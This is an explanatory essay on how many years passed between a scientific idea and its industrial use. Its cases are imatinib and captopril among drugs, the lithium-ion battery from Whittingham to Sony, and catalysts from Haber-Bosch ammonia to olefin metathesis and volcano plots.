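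Chemists made and tested hundreds of variants. Adding a small carbon group to one ring kept or increased the activity against tyrosine kinases. Adding a nitrogen-containing ring called N-methylpiperazine made the compound dissolve better in water and allowed patients to take it by mouth. The team knew from theory which kind of enzyme to block, but they found the molecule by screening and systematic modification, so imatinib is only partly a case of theory-guided design.

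The oncologist Brian Druker had wanted to use a kinase inhibitor against this leukaemia since the 1980s. In 1993 he set up a laboratory to find one and asked Lydon for compounds to test. In 1996 they reported that imatinib killed cells that depended on BCR-ABL and spared normal ones.

The first patient did not receive imatinib until June 1998. The Lasker Foundation, which honoured Druker, Lydon and Charles Sawyers in 2009, gives several reasons for the wait. Ciba-Geigy merged with Sandoz to form Novartis, and Lydon left soon afterwards. Toxicity concerns arose, though Druker thought doctors could manage them. Managers were also unenthusiastic because kinase inhibitors were unproven and the disease was so uncommon that the market looked small. Druker lobbied the company to go ahead. It isn't clear how much of the two-year delay came from doubts about sales and how much from doubts about safety.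 By 2009 about 148,000 people were taking imatinib, including 28,000 with a stomach and bowel tumour that it also treats.

The trial went quickly. Each month, one patient at each of three hospitals started treatment, at a higher dose than the previous month's group if the earlier patients had no severe side effects. Blood counts returned to normal in 53 of the 54 patients who took at least 300 milligrams a day. The FDA approved imatinib in May 2001 after a record-fast review of less than three months, while a trial comparing it with the standard treatment in about 1,000 patients was still going on.

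Crystallographers worked out how imatinib distinguishes between kinases only in 2000, when the drug was already in trials. Schindler, Bornmann and colleagues crystallised the kinase part of ABL with a close relative of imatinib (*Structural mechanism for STI-571 inhibition of Abelson tyrosine kinase*). The drug binds only when the enzyme is switched off, with a loop near the active site folded into a distinctive position. Kinases resemble each other much more closely when they are active, which helps to explain why the sceptics expected any inhibitor to block them all. Ciba-Geigy's chemists found imatinib before anyone had seen the difference in shape that it exploits.

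The crystal structure became useful when some patients relapsed. Sawyers found that their BCR-ABL had mutated, and the structure showed how one mutation put a bulky group where imatinib needs to fit. Many other mutations probably stopped the enzyme from folding into its inactive shape. Sawyers therefore proposed looking for a drug that could also bind the active shape, and worked on one, dasatinib, with Bristol Myers Squibb. The FDA approved dasatinib in 2006. It worked against most of the mutations but not the one with the bulky group. Chemists used computers and the enzyme's structure to help design another drug, ponatinib, for that mutation.

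### How much came before the molecule, and how much after?

Times in the table start from the identification of each drug's target. For saquinavir and imatinib, the date given for the molecule is the year researchers first described it or reported its effects. Chemists must have made both somewhat earlier, so the last column gives a minimum for these two.

| Drug | Target identified | Molecule made or reported | US approval | Years from target to molecule | Years from molecule to approval |
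|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Captopril | 1954 | 1975 | 1981 | 21 | 6 |
| Saquinavir | 1985 | 1990 | 1995 | 5 | 5 |
| Imatinib | 1986 | 1996 | 2001 | 10 | 5 |

The years before the molecule cover different things for each drug. For 13 of captopril's 21 years, Squibb had no project on ACE. If the count starts with the project in 1967, about seven years came before the design and seven after. Counting imatinib from the discovery of the abnormal chromosome would add 26 years, most of them spent finding out what the chromosome did. Saquinavir's count is only five years, partly because chemists could borrow a method from the work on renin.

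The time after the molecule was made varied less, and most of it was spent on testing, regulatory review and, for imatinib, persuading the company. These drugs still moved unusually fast. Captopril took about four years from first trial to approval and imatinib less than three, compared with a median of eight years for the drugs McNamee and colleagues studied. Trials need fewer patients and less time to show that a drug works when it helps almost everyone who takes it, so better design might shorten testing by producing drugs with larger effects. But drugs with large effects are also more likely to win awards and attract historians, so these three cases probably make the method look faster than it usually is.

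The first renin inhibitor took about 30 years to reach approval. Researchers started designing these drugs in the late 1970s, and had a model of the enzyme by 1983 and crystal structures by the early 1990s. Most of the large drug companies that tried could not make a renin inhibitor that the body absorbed well, and the FDA did not approve the first one, aliskiren, until 2007. Cushman and Ondetti themselves warned against reading too much into captopril. They said many other approaches had looked just as rational and had failed, sometimes because the reasoning was wrong and sometimes because people gave up too soon.

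## Why did lithium batteries take so long to reach the market?

The lithium-ion battery took about as long to develop as many drugs, even though batteries need no clinical trials. M. Stanley Whittingham, a chemist at the oil company Exxon, worked out the principle behind it in 1972, and Sony began selling the first one in 1991. For 13 of those 19 years, nobody had a pair of electrodes that was both safe and compact enough for portable devices. Developers spent the other six years on safety tests, manufacturing and finding a buyer.

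### How intercalation stores electricity

Intercalation is the reversible insertion of atoms or ions (electrically charged atoms) into gaps in a solid, usually between its layers, without breaking up the solid's structure. Titanium disulfide, for example, consists of stacked sheets, and lithium ions can move in and out of the gaps between them. Whittingham (2019) reports in *The Origins of the Lithium Battery* that the material swells by less than 10% as lithium enters and returns to its initial state when the lithium leaves.

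A rechargeable cell has two electrodes with an electrolyte between them, which lets ions through but not electrons. While the cell powers a device, lithium atoms at the negative electrode (the anode) each give up an electron. The electrons travel through the device and the ions cross the electrolyte. They meet again at the positive electrode (the cathode), where the ions settle between the layers. With an anode of lithium metal and a cathode of titanium disulfide, the reaction is:

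x Li + TiS₂ ⇌ LiₓTiS₂

Here x is the fraction of the available sites that lithium occupies, from 0 to 1. A charger drives the reaction backwards.

The voltage depends on how much energy a lithium atom loses by moving from one electrode to the other:

V = (μ_anode − μ_cathode) / e

In this equation, μ is the energy per lithium atom in each electrode (its chemical potential) and e is the charge of one electron. A cell delivers energy equal to its voltage times the charge that flows. Designers can therefore improve a cell by widening the energy gap between the electrodes or by fitting more lithium into each gram. Lithium metal is the obvious anode on both counts, because it is very light and gives up electrons readily.

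Cathodes are harder to choose. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Scientific Background on the Nobel Prize in Chemistry 2019* (2019) lists seven requirements for an ideal cathode. It should release a large and steady amount of energy as lithium enters, barely change its structure, let ions move quickly, react reversibly, conduct electrons, neither dissolve in the electrolyte nor absorb it, and do all this near room temperature.

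### Exxon's lithium-metal battery

Whittingham's group at Exxon was studying superconductors when he noticed that potassium entered layers of tantalum disulfide even from a solution in water. This meant that the reaction released a good deal of energy, and he thought a similar reaction could store electricity. Walter Rüdorff had already put lithium into titanium disulfide in 1965, but battery chemists did not think of lithium as entering a solid in this way. Whittingham recalls that in 1972 they still described lithium's reaction with vanadium oxide as forming two new compounds, although the lithium actually enters the oxide.

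The design itself took about three months. According to Battery Technology's *Fifty Years Later*, Whittingham had working cells by December 1972. A month later he explained them to a subcommittee of Exxon's board in at most ten minutes, and the company decided within a week to invest. A cell he described in 1976 gave 2.5 volts. In another test, a cell went through 1,100 cycles of gentle charging and discharging with no significant loss of reversibility.

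Lithium metal was the main technical problem. When a cell recharges, lithium ions return to the anode and form solid metal unevenly across its surface. Over many cycles, the metal builds up into needles called dendrites. A needle that reaches the cathode short-circuits the cell and can set the electrolyte on fire. Exxon used a safer alloy of lithium and aluminium in its commercial cells, but these wore out after fewer cycles. They did better under light use. In 1977 Whittingham built a clock with a solar cell to keep its battery charged, and it was still running in 2019.

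Exxon's only commercial customer was a Swiss maker of solar watches. Exxon later licensed the technology to three other companies and stopped work on it. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences blames the dendrites. Whittingham blames the market, and Battery Technology quotes him as saying, "Our invention was just too early." Both explanations are plausible. Watch batteries are used lightly, but they earn an oil company very little. Batteries for electric cars might have earned enough, but they would have had to be large and survive hard use, and Exxon's interest in electric cars faded as the oil crisis eased.

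### A battery that reached customers before it was safe

A Canadian company, Moli Energy, continued to develop lithium-metal batteries. The physicist Rudi Haering founded it in 1977 with the University of British Columbia and a mining company. Its batteries had molybdenum disulfide cathodes. Jarratt (2020), in *New lessons from the epic story of Moli Energy*, dates the company's 2.2-volt battery to 1984 and its first sales to 1988, when the Japanese telephone company NTT used the battery in mobile phones.

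On 10 August 1989, one of these phones caught fire and slightly burned its user. The companies recalled 10,000 phones. Moli's sales stopped, and early in 1990 the company went into receivership. A group of Japanese companies bought it for about 4% of what investors had put in.

Moli's first inquiry blamed manufacturing damage that had caused a short circuit inside the cell. Months later, investigators concluded that lithium metal itself was unsuitable. The metal could not safely withstand being discharged over several days and recharged in a few hours, which was how people used their phones. Tests that charged cells as slowly as they discharged them could have missed the problem.

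Researchers had known about dendrites since the 1970s, but Moli misjudged how well its cells controlled them. Moli began selling its battery 11 years after the company was founded, but the battery never became reliable, so those 11 years do not measure how long it took to develop a working lithium-metal battery. In 2015, researchers still had no generally accepted way to make lithium-metal anodes safe for repeated charging.

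### A cathode without an anode

The alternative was to use intercalation at both electrodes, so that lithium moved between two solids and never had to form metal. Rüdorff had already moved a different ion back and forth between two pieces of graphite in 1938. But lithium has a lower chemical potential when it is held in another solid than it does as a metal, so replacing the metal anode lowers the battery's voltage. Titanium disulfide gave only about 2.5 volts even with a lithium metal anode, and John Goodenough, a physicist who had moved to Oxford in 1976, thought that a safer anode would make the battery uncompetitive with existing ones.

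Goodenough looked for a higher-voltage cathode. Xie and Lu (2020) explain his reasoning in *A retrospective on lithium-ion batteries*. The outer electrons of oxygen in a metal oxide have lower energies than those of sulfur in a metal sulfide, so a layered oxide should accept lithium at a higher voltage than a sulfide with a similar structure. Goodenough also expected lithium to move fast enough through closely packed oxygen atoms.

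Theory narrowed the search to oxides, but researchers had to find the best one by experiment. Eisler (2016), in *Cold War computers, California supercars, and the pursuit of lithium-ion power*, describes long experiments in which Goodenough, Koichi Mizushima and others measured how much lithium they could remove from different oxides. They could remove 80% of the lithium from a nickel oxide, but it was unstable and hard to make. They could remove about 60% from cobalt oxide, which produced 4 volts against lithium metal. They published the cobalt oxide results in 1980.

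Battery manufacturers in Britain, the United States and mainland Europe were not interested in Goodenough's cobalt-based cathode. They had no safe anode to go with it, and cobalt was too expensive for car batteries. Oxford would not pay for a patent, so Goodenough signed away his rights to a government laboratory that would. According to Battery Technology, the patent lay unused for eight years until Sony called to ask for a licence. Sony may have known of it much earlier. Yoshio Nishi, who led Sony's battery team, told New Electronics (*Lithium ion remains the technology of choice, says battery pioneer*) that the company applied for its own patents in July 1980 and found that Goodenough had applied in April.

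### Yoshino's search for an anode

In his Nobel lecture, *Brief History and Future of the Lithium-Ion Battery*, Akira Yoshino (2019) of the Japanese chemical company Asahi Kasei says he began in 1981 with polyacetylene, a plastic that conducts electricity. Most researchers wanted to make cathodes from it because the form used in cathodes was stable in air and water. Yoshino instead tried it as an anode to replace lithium metal, which had kept rechargeable lithium batteries off the market.

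The plastic anode worked well on its own, but Yoshino had no suitable cathode when he tried to assemble a complete battery. He lists 15 cathode materials that other researchers were using, none of which contained lithium. In their batteries, the lithium-metal anode supplied it. If he had paired one of these cathodes with a plastic anode, neither electrode would have contained lithium.

On the last working day of 1982, Yoshino was clearing his office and read some papers he had put aside. In one of them, Goodenough and his coauthors described a cobalt oxide that already contained lithium and mentioned that they had no suitable anode. Yoshino had a small cell working in a test tube early in 1983.

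The polyacetylene cell was light, but the plastic has a density of only 1.2 grams per cubic centimetre, so the battery took up about as much room as a lead-acid battery of the same capacity. The plastic also deteriorated in heat. In 1984 Yoshino's team turned to carbon, which is denser and has a similar arrangement of bonds. They tested samples from various manufacturers, but none worked, and the project stalled.

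Graphite, the most orderly form of carbon, had looked especially promising. Chemists had shown in the 1970s that lithium would enter it. But molecules of propylene carbonate, the usual electrolyte solvent, entered with the lithium and forced the graphite's layers apart.

The solution came from a fibre laboratory elsewhere in Asahi Kasei, which was growing a new carbon fibre from hot gas at 1,000 °C. Carbon made at this relatively low temperature is usually less orderly, but this fibre was orderly enough to hold lithium without falling apart. Yoshino applied for a patent on the combination of carbon and cobalt oxide in 1985. His group also found grades of petroleum coke, a residue from oil refining, that worked. Xie and Lu explain that disordered regions in the coke pin its layers together. This makes the coke stable but reduces its capacity to about half that of graphite.

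Yoshino still had to show that the battery was safe, and there was no standard test for one like it. His team drew on tests of similar products and chose more than ten tests, some of them potentially dangerous. They considered using a riverbank near the laboratory but did not expect the local authority to allow it. Asahi Kasei's explosives division let them use its test site in the mountains.

In one test, they dropped a steel weight on the new battery and on a lithium-metal battery. The lithium-metal battery burst into flames after 20 seconds, while the new one showed no sign of danger an hour later. Yoshino says this result guaranteed that the research could continue.

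### From prototype to product

Asahi Kasei had a good design in 1985 but had never made rechargeable batteries. The Asia Business Daily's *'Sony' Camcorder Equipped with the 'Dream Battery'* says that the company lacked the machines for coating and winding electrodes, produced only crude prototypes and did not know who would buy the battery. In October 1987 some of its staff took prototypes to Sony's camcorder division. Sony wanted smaller camcorders and was having trouble developing a battery for them.

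Sony and Asahi Kasei worked together, but it is unclear how much Sony took from Asahi Kasei. Sony's history does not mention the collaboration, and Yoshino wrote that he did not know exactly how Sony had developed its battery. When Sony announced its battery in 1991, Asahi Kasei's researchers took one apart and found cobalt oxide and carbon inside. Asahi Kasei gave up developing the battery alone and formed a joint venture with Toshiba.

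Sony had its own doubters. Nishi told Flavell-While, in *Yoshio Nishi*, that Sony's sales staff objected to the project, and that many battery companies expected nickel-metal hydride to be the next rechargeable battery. His team also met several problems that had little to do with the choice of materials:

- The usual way of making cobalt oxide gave a very fine powder with a large surface area. A short circuit could make all of it react at once, so the team had to learn to make coarser particles.
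- The solvents and the lithium-filled carbon could burn. Engineers added vents, a separator whose pores closed when it got hot, and a link that disconnected the cathode if pressure built up.
- In the laboratory, the team had heated hard carbon, a disordered form of carbon, and then ground it up. For the factory they reversed the order to make grinding easier. The resulting powder was less active and would hardly stick to the electrode.

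Sony's engineers discovered a fault with the hard carbon anode on the day of the production line's opening ceremony. Nishi missed the ceremony to look for a solution, which turned out to be a better binder. The fault may not have delayed the 1991 launch, because the first battery sold had a petroleum coke anode and hard carbon came in a later version.

The first battery stored about 80 watt-hours per kilogram, and its early market was camcorders. Mobile phones, a market that battery designers in 1972 could not have aimed at, made it a mass product, partly because phone circuits changed. Yoshino explains that early mobile phones ran at 5.5 volts, which required five nickel-metal hydride cells or two lithium-ion cells. Digital phones ran at 3 volts, which required three nickel-metal hydride cells but only one lithium-ion cell, so phones became smaller and manufacturers soon switched completely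 to lithium-ion.

### Lithium iron phosphate

Improving just one part of an existing battery can also take years. Goodenough's group reported lithium iron phosphate, a cathode material that avoids expensive cobalt, in 1997, but Eisler says that Goodenough and a doctoral student had recognised its promise in the early 1990s.

Iron is cheap, but simple iron oxides give less than 2.5 volts. The theory for raising that voltage came from work in the late 1980s, when Goodenough and Arumugam Manthiram studied compounds in which the oxygen also bonds strongly to another element, such as sulfur. This weakens the oxygen's bond with iron, which changes the energy of iron's electrons and raises the voltage. An iron sulfate gave 3.6 volts. The strong bonds also hold on to the oxygen when the battery gets hot, so less of it is released to feed a fire. Phosphate has the same two advantages.

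But iron phosphate conducts electrons poorly, and lithium moves through it in separate channels that a single defect can block. Researchers improved it by making the particles tiny, which shortened the channels, and by coating them with carbon to carry the electrons. An American start-up, A123 Systems, then offered iron phosphate cells for the Chevrolet Volt, which General Motors began developing in 2006. General Motors chose a manganese-based rival cell that was less safe but more powerful.

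Iron phosphate was in extensive commercial use by 2019, especially in China, according to Whittingham. Mass use therefore came at most 22 years after the material was reported, and possibly several years sooner, since he does not say when it began. Part of the wait was for electric cars, whose sales were disappointing until about 2015, when they began to rise quickly in response to Chinese regulation. Development took most of two decades even though the material could share a cell design and a carbon anode with existing batteries.

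### Lithium–sulfur, solid-state and sodium-ion cells

Sulfur looks like an excellent cathode on paper. The maximum charge that a gram of material can store, in milliampere-hours, is:

Q = nF / 3.6M

Here n is the number of electrons that each unit of the material accepts, F is the charge on a mole of electrons (96,485 coulombs) and M is the mass of a mole of the material in grams. A sulfur atom accepts two electrons and a mole of sulfur weighs about 32 grams, so sulfur's capacity is roughly 1,675 milliamp-hours per gram. *Born-Qualified* (Spurgeon, Abolhasani and colleagues, 2026) puts this capacity at five to ten times that of lithium-ion batteries.

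The estimated real improvement is about twofold. The formula counts only the sulfur, but a working electrode needs carbon to carry electrons, a binder to hold it together and metal foil to collect the current. Lithium–sulfur cells also run at only about 2 volts, so each unit of charge delivers less energy.

The other problem is that the cell loses capacity as it operates, because compounds of lithium and sulfur dissolve in the electrolyte and drift between the electrodes. The loss accelerates after about 100 cycles. Much of the research in the 2000s used coin-sized cells and stopped after 50 to 200 cycles, so some tests ended before the worst of the loss began. Lithium–sulfur batteries were still not in widespread use in May 2026.

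Solid-state cells replace the flammable liquid electrolyte with a solid, which might also hold back dendrites and make lithium-metal anodes usable. Researchers have known since 1967 that sodium ions can move quickly through a solid ceramic, and Ford soon used this ceramic in an experimental battery. But that battery had molten electrodes and had to run at 300 to 350 °C. A solid-state battery for a car or phone has to keep solid surfaces in close contact at ordinary temperatures while the electrodes swell and shrink.

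Sodium-ion cells work like lithium-ion cells but use a much more abundant element. This idea is also old, since the early work at Exxon showed that sodium, too, could enter titanium disulfide. Sodium ions are larger and heavier than lithium ions, and the cells generally store less energy for their weight, so they have to compete mainly on cost against lithium batteries that have had decades of improvement.

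Spurgeon and colleagues estimate that iron phosphate batteries and a family based on nickel, manganese and cobalt, together with their derivatives, held 80% of the market in May 2026. All other batteries, including sodium-ion, solid-state and lithium–sulfur cells, therefore shared the remaining 20%. A pilot line would not be good evidence that one of these three is about to take a large share, because it shows that a company can make the cells, but not that it can make them cheaply or that they will last. Moli failed even with a full-scale factory and a large customer.

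### Which failures could theory have predicted?

Researchers at the time could use theory to predict fairly well how much energy a material could store, but theory was much less helpful for predicting how the material's surface would behave after many charges.

| Problem | What researchers could have worked out beforehand | What they had to learn by experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Sulfide cathodes gave a low voltage | Oxides should do better | Which oxide would release enough lithium and stay stable |
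| Lithium metal reacted with the electrolyte | The reaction was likely | Whether a protective film would hold, and how needles grew in real use |
| Yoshino's first anode had no matching cathode | One electrode had to contain lithium | Nothing more |
| Polyacetylene batteries were bulky | The volume, from the plastic's density | How quickly heat damaged the plastic |
| Graphite came apart | Very little | Which solvent would protect it |
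| Hard carbon would not stick | Perhaps that the order of grinding and heating mattered | How much it mattered, and which binder would work |

The two problems with polyacetylene that Yoshino could have foreseen delayed him, but probably account for little of the 19 years. If he had foreseen them, he might have started with carbon in 1981, when Bell Laboratories patented a carbon anode for lithium batteries. He would then have run into the problem with graphite three years earlier, with no better way to solve it.

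Lithium metal is a less clear case. Xie and Lu describe a rule that an electrolyte is stable only if its lowest empty electron level lies above the energy of the anode's electrons. No practical liquid electrolyte meets this condition with lithium metal, so the metal passes electrons to the liquid and breaks it down. But the products can form a film that stops the reaction, and batteries with such a film can work very well. Researchers can use the rule to predict that a film is necessary, but not whether it will be good enough.

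Graphite needed this kind of film. Around 1990, researchers at Sanyo and a group that included Jeff Dahn, Moli's former research director, found that graphite survived if the electrolyte contained ethylene carbonate. This solvent differs from propylene carbonate by one small carbon group. As it breaks down, it leaves a film on the graphite that lets lithium through and keeps the solvent out. Propylene carbonate does not form a proper film and, according to *Solvent Co-Intercalation Reactions for Batteries and Beyond*, releases propane inside the graphite, which forces the layers apart.

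Chemists had generally ignored ethylene carbonate as a battery solvent because it is solid at room temperature (it melts at 36 °C). Nishi's team at Sony considered it but concluded that no added solvent would lower its melting point enough. Mixtures of ethylene carbonate and thinner solvents later became standard. Together with graphite anodes, they doubled the energy a battery of a given size could store, from about 200 to 400 watt-hours per litre.

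Chemists were still trying to explain the difference between the two solvents long after phones relied on it. *Explaining the EC–PC disparity in Li-ion batteries* (2024) offered a new explanation based on the physical stiffness of the boundary between liquid and graphite, rather than on the solvents' chemistry. According to *Easy-peasy*, Skoltech's article about the research, decades of work had produced numerous hypotheses but no consensus. A designer in 1980 who wanted to choose the right solvent by theory alone would have needed to explain the difference, while Sanyo's researchers and Dahn's group needed only to try the solvent and see that the graphite survived.

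## How long did catalysts take from theory to industrial use?

Some catalysts have reached industry much faster than the lithium-ion battery did, and others much more slowly. In 1913, the German chemical company BASF opened the first plant for making ammonia from nitrogen and hydrogen, four years after the process first ran continuously in a laboratory. Catalysts for olefin metathesis, a reaction that rearranges carbon compounds, became practical for most chemists about 24 years after Yves Chauvin worked out how the reaction happens. Researchers used calculations to choose a platinum–yttrium catalyst for fuel cells in 2009, but in 2026 fuel cells still relied on other platinum catalysts.

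### Activity, selectivity and lifetime

A catalyst speeds up a chemical reaction without being used up. It also speeds up the reverse reaction, so it brings a mixture to its final balance (equilibrium) sooner but does not change that balance.

A useful catalyst must be active, meaning it makes a lot of product per hour. It must be selective, turning the starting materials into the desired product rather than into something else. It must also last a long time, because a factory can't stop every few hours to replace it.

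Improving one of these can harm another. For example, smaller metal particles are more active because they expose more surface per gram. But *Emerging strategies for durable Pt catalysts in PEMFCs* (Chen, Meng and colleagues, 2026) reports that platinum particles about 3 nanometres across dissolve up to nine times as fast as particles of about 5 nanometres.

### Ammonia: from bench to plant in four years

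Chemists knew at the start of the nineteenth century that nitrogen and hydrogen could form ammonia, but it took them another hundred years to make useful amounts this way. The reaction is:

N₂ + 3H₂ ⇌ 2NH₃

Four volumes of gas become two, so high pressure favours ammonia. The reaction also releases heat, so high temperatures favour the breakdown of ammonia. At equilibrium, if the gases behave ideally:

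x = P √(K · n · h³)

Here x, n and h are the fractions of ammonia, nitrogen and hydrogen in the gas, P is the pressure, and K is a constant that gets smaller as the temperature rises. As long as there is little ammonia, n and h barely change, so doubling the pressure roughly doubles the ammonia. Fritz Haber, a German chemist, needed a low temperature for a good yield, but catalysts worked fast enough only when hot. High pressure could make up for some of the yield lost to heat.

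Haber knew this when he published his first measurements in 1905, but had decided against high pressure because the equipment was too difficult. *Making Ammonia* (Johnson, 2022) describes how a rival, Walther Nernst, changed Haber's mind. Nernst had found a way to calculate the equilibrium from measurements of heat, and at a meeting in 1907 he criticised Haber's figures as very inaccurate and proposed that he repeat the measurements at higher pressure. Haber did so with his assistant Robert Le Rossignol, made an agreement with BASF in 1908, and delivered a working bench apparatus on 2 July 1909.

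Haber knew from theory what conditions to aim for, but not which catalyst to use. His best catalysts were osmium and uranium. Osmium turned into a vapour on contact with air, and the world's supply was at most a few dozen kilograms. Traces of oxygen or water ruined uranium.

Alwin Mittasch led BASF's search for a better catalyst. Carl Bosch, who ran the whole project, recalled in his Nobel lecture, *The development of the chemical high pressure method* (1932), that 24 small reactors ran day and night for years and that the number of tests grew to 20,000. Johnson gives 20,000 as the number of materials, which probably counts some materials more than once. A narrower count, for 1909 to 1912, is more than 2,500 catalysts in over 6,500 experiments.

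The key idea, mixed catalysts, came early in the search. BASF's patent on them dates from January 1910, six months after Haber's demonstration. Haber and Mittasch had both thought pure substances were important, and Haber wrote to BASF that his side had tried pure iron hundreds of times before impure iron finally worked. Mittasch's team settled on porous iron with added alumina and an alkali.

BASF's chemists guessed that the additives formed a fine skeleton that kept the iron's surface from deteriorating. Bosch called their early idea broadly correct, but said it took many years of study to explain how the mixtures worked. Gerhard Ertl later used spectroscopy to establish how nitrogen molecules split on iron, as the Nobel Foundation's *Nitrogen becomes artificial fertilizer* describes. The Fritz Haber Institute's *Behind the scenes of ammonia synthesis* (2025) reports new findings about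 what the additives do in the industrial catalyst, more than a century after factories began using it. Researchers therefore used theory to narrow the search by setting the conditions, but they found the material by trial and error and explained how it worked later.

#### How Bosch stopped hydrogen from destroying the reactor

Bosch's first two production tubes had steel walls about 3 centimetres thick, and both burst after 80 hours. He had expected trouble, so he had put them in a reinforced concrete chamber far from where people worked.

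Bosch first suspected nitrogen, which can make iron brittle, but chemical analysis found none in the damaged steel. He had started out as a metallurgist, so he examined the metal's structure, which chemical engineers rarely did at the time. Hydrogen had entered the hot steel and reacted with the carbon that gave it strength, producing methane. The methane was trapped in the metal at very high pressure and cracked it.

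The other metals his team tried as a protective layer either broke down or let hydrogen through. Bosch then separated the wall's two functions, using a thin inner lining of soft steel to hold in the gas and a strong outer jacket to withstand the pressure. Hydrogen still seeped through the lining, but small holes in the jacket let it escape before it could build up and attack the outer steel. The lining became brittle, but it was pressed so tightly against the jacket that it could not expand and crack. The tubes had burst in 1910, and the first reactor with a lining dates from March 1911.

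The new reactors also failed. BASF heated them from outside, which weakened the jackets until they buckled and exploded, so the engineers moved the heating inside. The compressors on sale could run for half a day at most without stopping, and Bosch's team needed years to build ones that could run for six months.

#### Why was ammonia so fast?

Part of the apparent speed comes from the choice of start date. Ammonia synthesis reached industrial use four years after the bench apparatus, eight years after Haber's 1905 paper and more than a century after the reaction was first known. Haber also relied on thermodynamics that other scientists had spent much of that century developing.

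Even so, four years is fast for a process that needed a new catalyst and a new kind of reactor. The First World War greatly expanded production but can't explain the speed of the first plant, which opened the year before the war began. BASF had other advantages:

- Bosch's staff worked on the hydrogen supply, the catalyst and the reactor at the same time, and he thought that no single problem had ever occupied so many people.
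- BASF already ran a large catalytic process for making sulphuric acid. It was also used to long projects, having spent 17 years on synthetic indigo.
- Farmers already bought nitrogen fertiliser, much of it from natural deposits in Chile, so BASF did not have to create a market.
- Nitrogen and hydrogen form little except ammonia under these conditions, so the catalyst needed activity and a long lifetime but hardly any selectivity.

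Operating the plant itself probably also helped BASF. When a tube burst in a concrete chamber, BASF lost money, but no customer was in danger, unlike when Moli Energy's phone battery caught fire. BASF's engineers could also keep the plant reliable by replacing worn linings and servicing the compressors.

### Olefin metathesis: a reaction before an explanation

Chemists had working metathesis catalysts for more than a decade before anyone knew how they worked. In metathesis, two olefins (molecules with a double bond between two carbon atoms) split at their double bonds and swap halves. For example, two molecules of propene (three carbon atoms each) become one of ethene (two carbon atoms) and one of butene (four).

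Industrial chemists came across the metathesis reaction in the 1950s, after Karl Ziegler's discoveries about making plastics from ethylene. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Development of the metathesis method in organic synthesis* (2005), they applied for patents on two versions in 1957, using mixtures of molybdenum oxide, alumina and a reactive aluminium compound. Nissim Calderon at the tyre company Goodyear later suggested that the two versions were the same reaction. The Academy's popular account, *The Nobel Prize in Chemistry 2005*, describes the early search for other catalysts as "fumbling in the dark".

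In 1971 Chauvin and his student Jean-Louis Hérisson published the mechanism of olefin metathesis that chemists now accept. The working part of the catalyst is a metal atom with a double bond to a carbon atom. These two atoms bond to the two carbon atoms of an olefin's double bond, forming a four-atom ring. The ring then splits the other way, releasing a new olefin and leaving the metal attached to half of the old one, ready to repeat the process. Chauvin reached this explanation by combining three published findings. He told the Nobel Foundation that it came to him at home on a Sunday afternoon (quoted in Chemistry World).

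The mechanism meant that chemists could build a molecule with a metal–carbon double bond and use it directly, instead of mixing metal compounds and hoping that the right structure would form. But the known molecules of this kind did not catalyse metathesis.

Richard Schrock made the next advance partly by accident. In the early 1970s, at the chemical company DuPont, he tried to attach five bulky carbon groups to a tantalum atom. He instead got a stable compound with a tantalum–carbon double bond, which he published in 1974. He made similar compounds that formed Chauvin's four-atom rings, but none catalysed metathesis. The first to do so came in 1980, after he had moved to MIT, and worked because it had alkoxides, groups that attach to the metal through oxygen. His group then concentrated on molybdenum and tungsten, the most active metals in the older mixtures, and reported its most efficient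 catalysts in 1990.

In the 1980s, Robert Grubbs's group at Caltech found that a simple ruthenium salt could link olefins into long chains even in water, which suggested that ruthenium catalysts might be easier to handle. The group's first well-defined ruthenium catalyst, reported in 1992, was not reactive enough, so they replaced some of the chemical groups attached to its phosphorus atoms. A related compound from 1995 became a commercial product. Organic chemists still used it more than any other metathesis catalyst in 2005, because it was stable in air and did not react with most other parts of a molecule.

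By then, chemists could also use their knowledge of the mechanism to choose smaller changes. The 1995 catalyst has two phosphines (groups attached through phosphorus), and Grubbs's group found that one of them has to come off before the reaction can start. In 1999 they made a more active catalyst by replacing one phosphine with a group that made the other come off sooner. Another chemist had already replaced both phosphines with groups of this type, but his compounds were only modestly active.

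Chauvin's theory narrowed the search to one kind of molecule, but chemists still had to make compounds to find the right metal and the groups around it. Schrock's best catalysts came 19 years after the theory, and the one that most chemists adopted came after 24. A theory that showed Schrock the metal needed alkoxides might have shortened the six years between his first tantalum compound and the first that worked. By 2005 chemists had used metathesis to make medicines, fuel additives and a material for baseball bats, according to the American radio station WLRN.

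### The Sabatier principle and volcano plots

Researchers can now calculate how strongly a molecule should bind to a metal surface before they make the catalyst. They interpret the result using the Sabatier principle, under which a catalyst should bind the reacting molecules strongly enough that they react, but not so strongly that they stay on the surface and block it. A graph of activity against binding strength therefore rises to a peak and falls again, so chemists call it a volcano plot.

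Ammonia shows how the two effects combine. The slow step is splitting a nitrogen molecule, and its energy barrier is lower on metals that hold nitrogen atoms more tightly. Logadottir, Rod and colleagues calculated in *The Brønsted-Evans-Polanyi Relation and the Volcano Plot for Ammonia Synthesis* that the barrier changes almost in a straight line with binding energy. In a simple model, the rate is:

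r = A · p · e^(−E/kT) · (1 − θ)²

Here E is the barrier, p is the pressure of nitrogen, T is the temperature, k is Boltzmann's constant, A is another constant and θ is the fraction of the surface occupied. The last term is squared because the two nitrogen atoms need two free places.

Suppose a new metal binds nitrogen more tightly and lowers the barrier by 0.1 electronvolts. At 400 °C, this makes the exponential term about 5.6 times as large. But if the tighter binding also reduces the free fraction of the surface from a half to a tenth, the last term falls by a factor of 25. The reaction would then run at less than a quarter of its former rate.

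To use a volcano plot, researchers also need to know where its peak is. *Prediction of optimal catalysts for a given chemical reaction* (2018) explains that theory had failed to predict the best binding strength for a given reaction, so researchers first had to measure the activity of a consistent set of catalysts. The paper proposes a way to avoid this step. It also says that chemists found most important industrial catalysts by luck and improved them by trial and error.

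### Cobalt–molybdenum

Cobalt binds nitrogen too weakly to be a good ammonia catalyst, and molybdenum binds it too strongly. In *Catalyst Design by Interpolation in the Periodic Table* (2001), Jacobsen, Dahl and colleagues proposed combining the two kinds of metal. Some of them worked at Haldor Topsøe, a Danish catalyst manufacturer, so industry knew of the idea from the start.

Researchers seem to have used theory to choose the material, but the order of publication leaves room for doubt. More than a year before the theoretical paper appeared, Jacobsen (2000) reported in *Novel class of ammonia synthesis catalysts* that a cobalt–molybdenum nitride with added caesium was more active than the commercial iron catalyst. The researchers may have done the calculations first and published them later, but the publication dates can't show whether they did.

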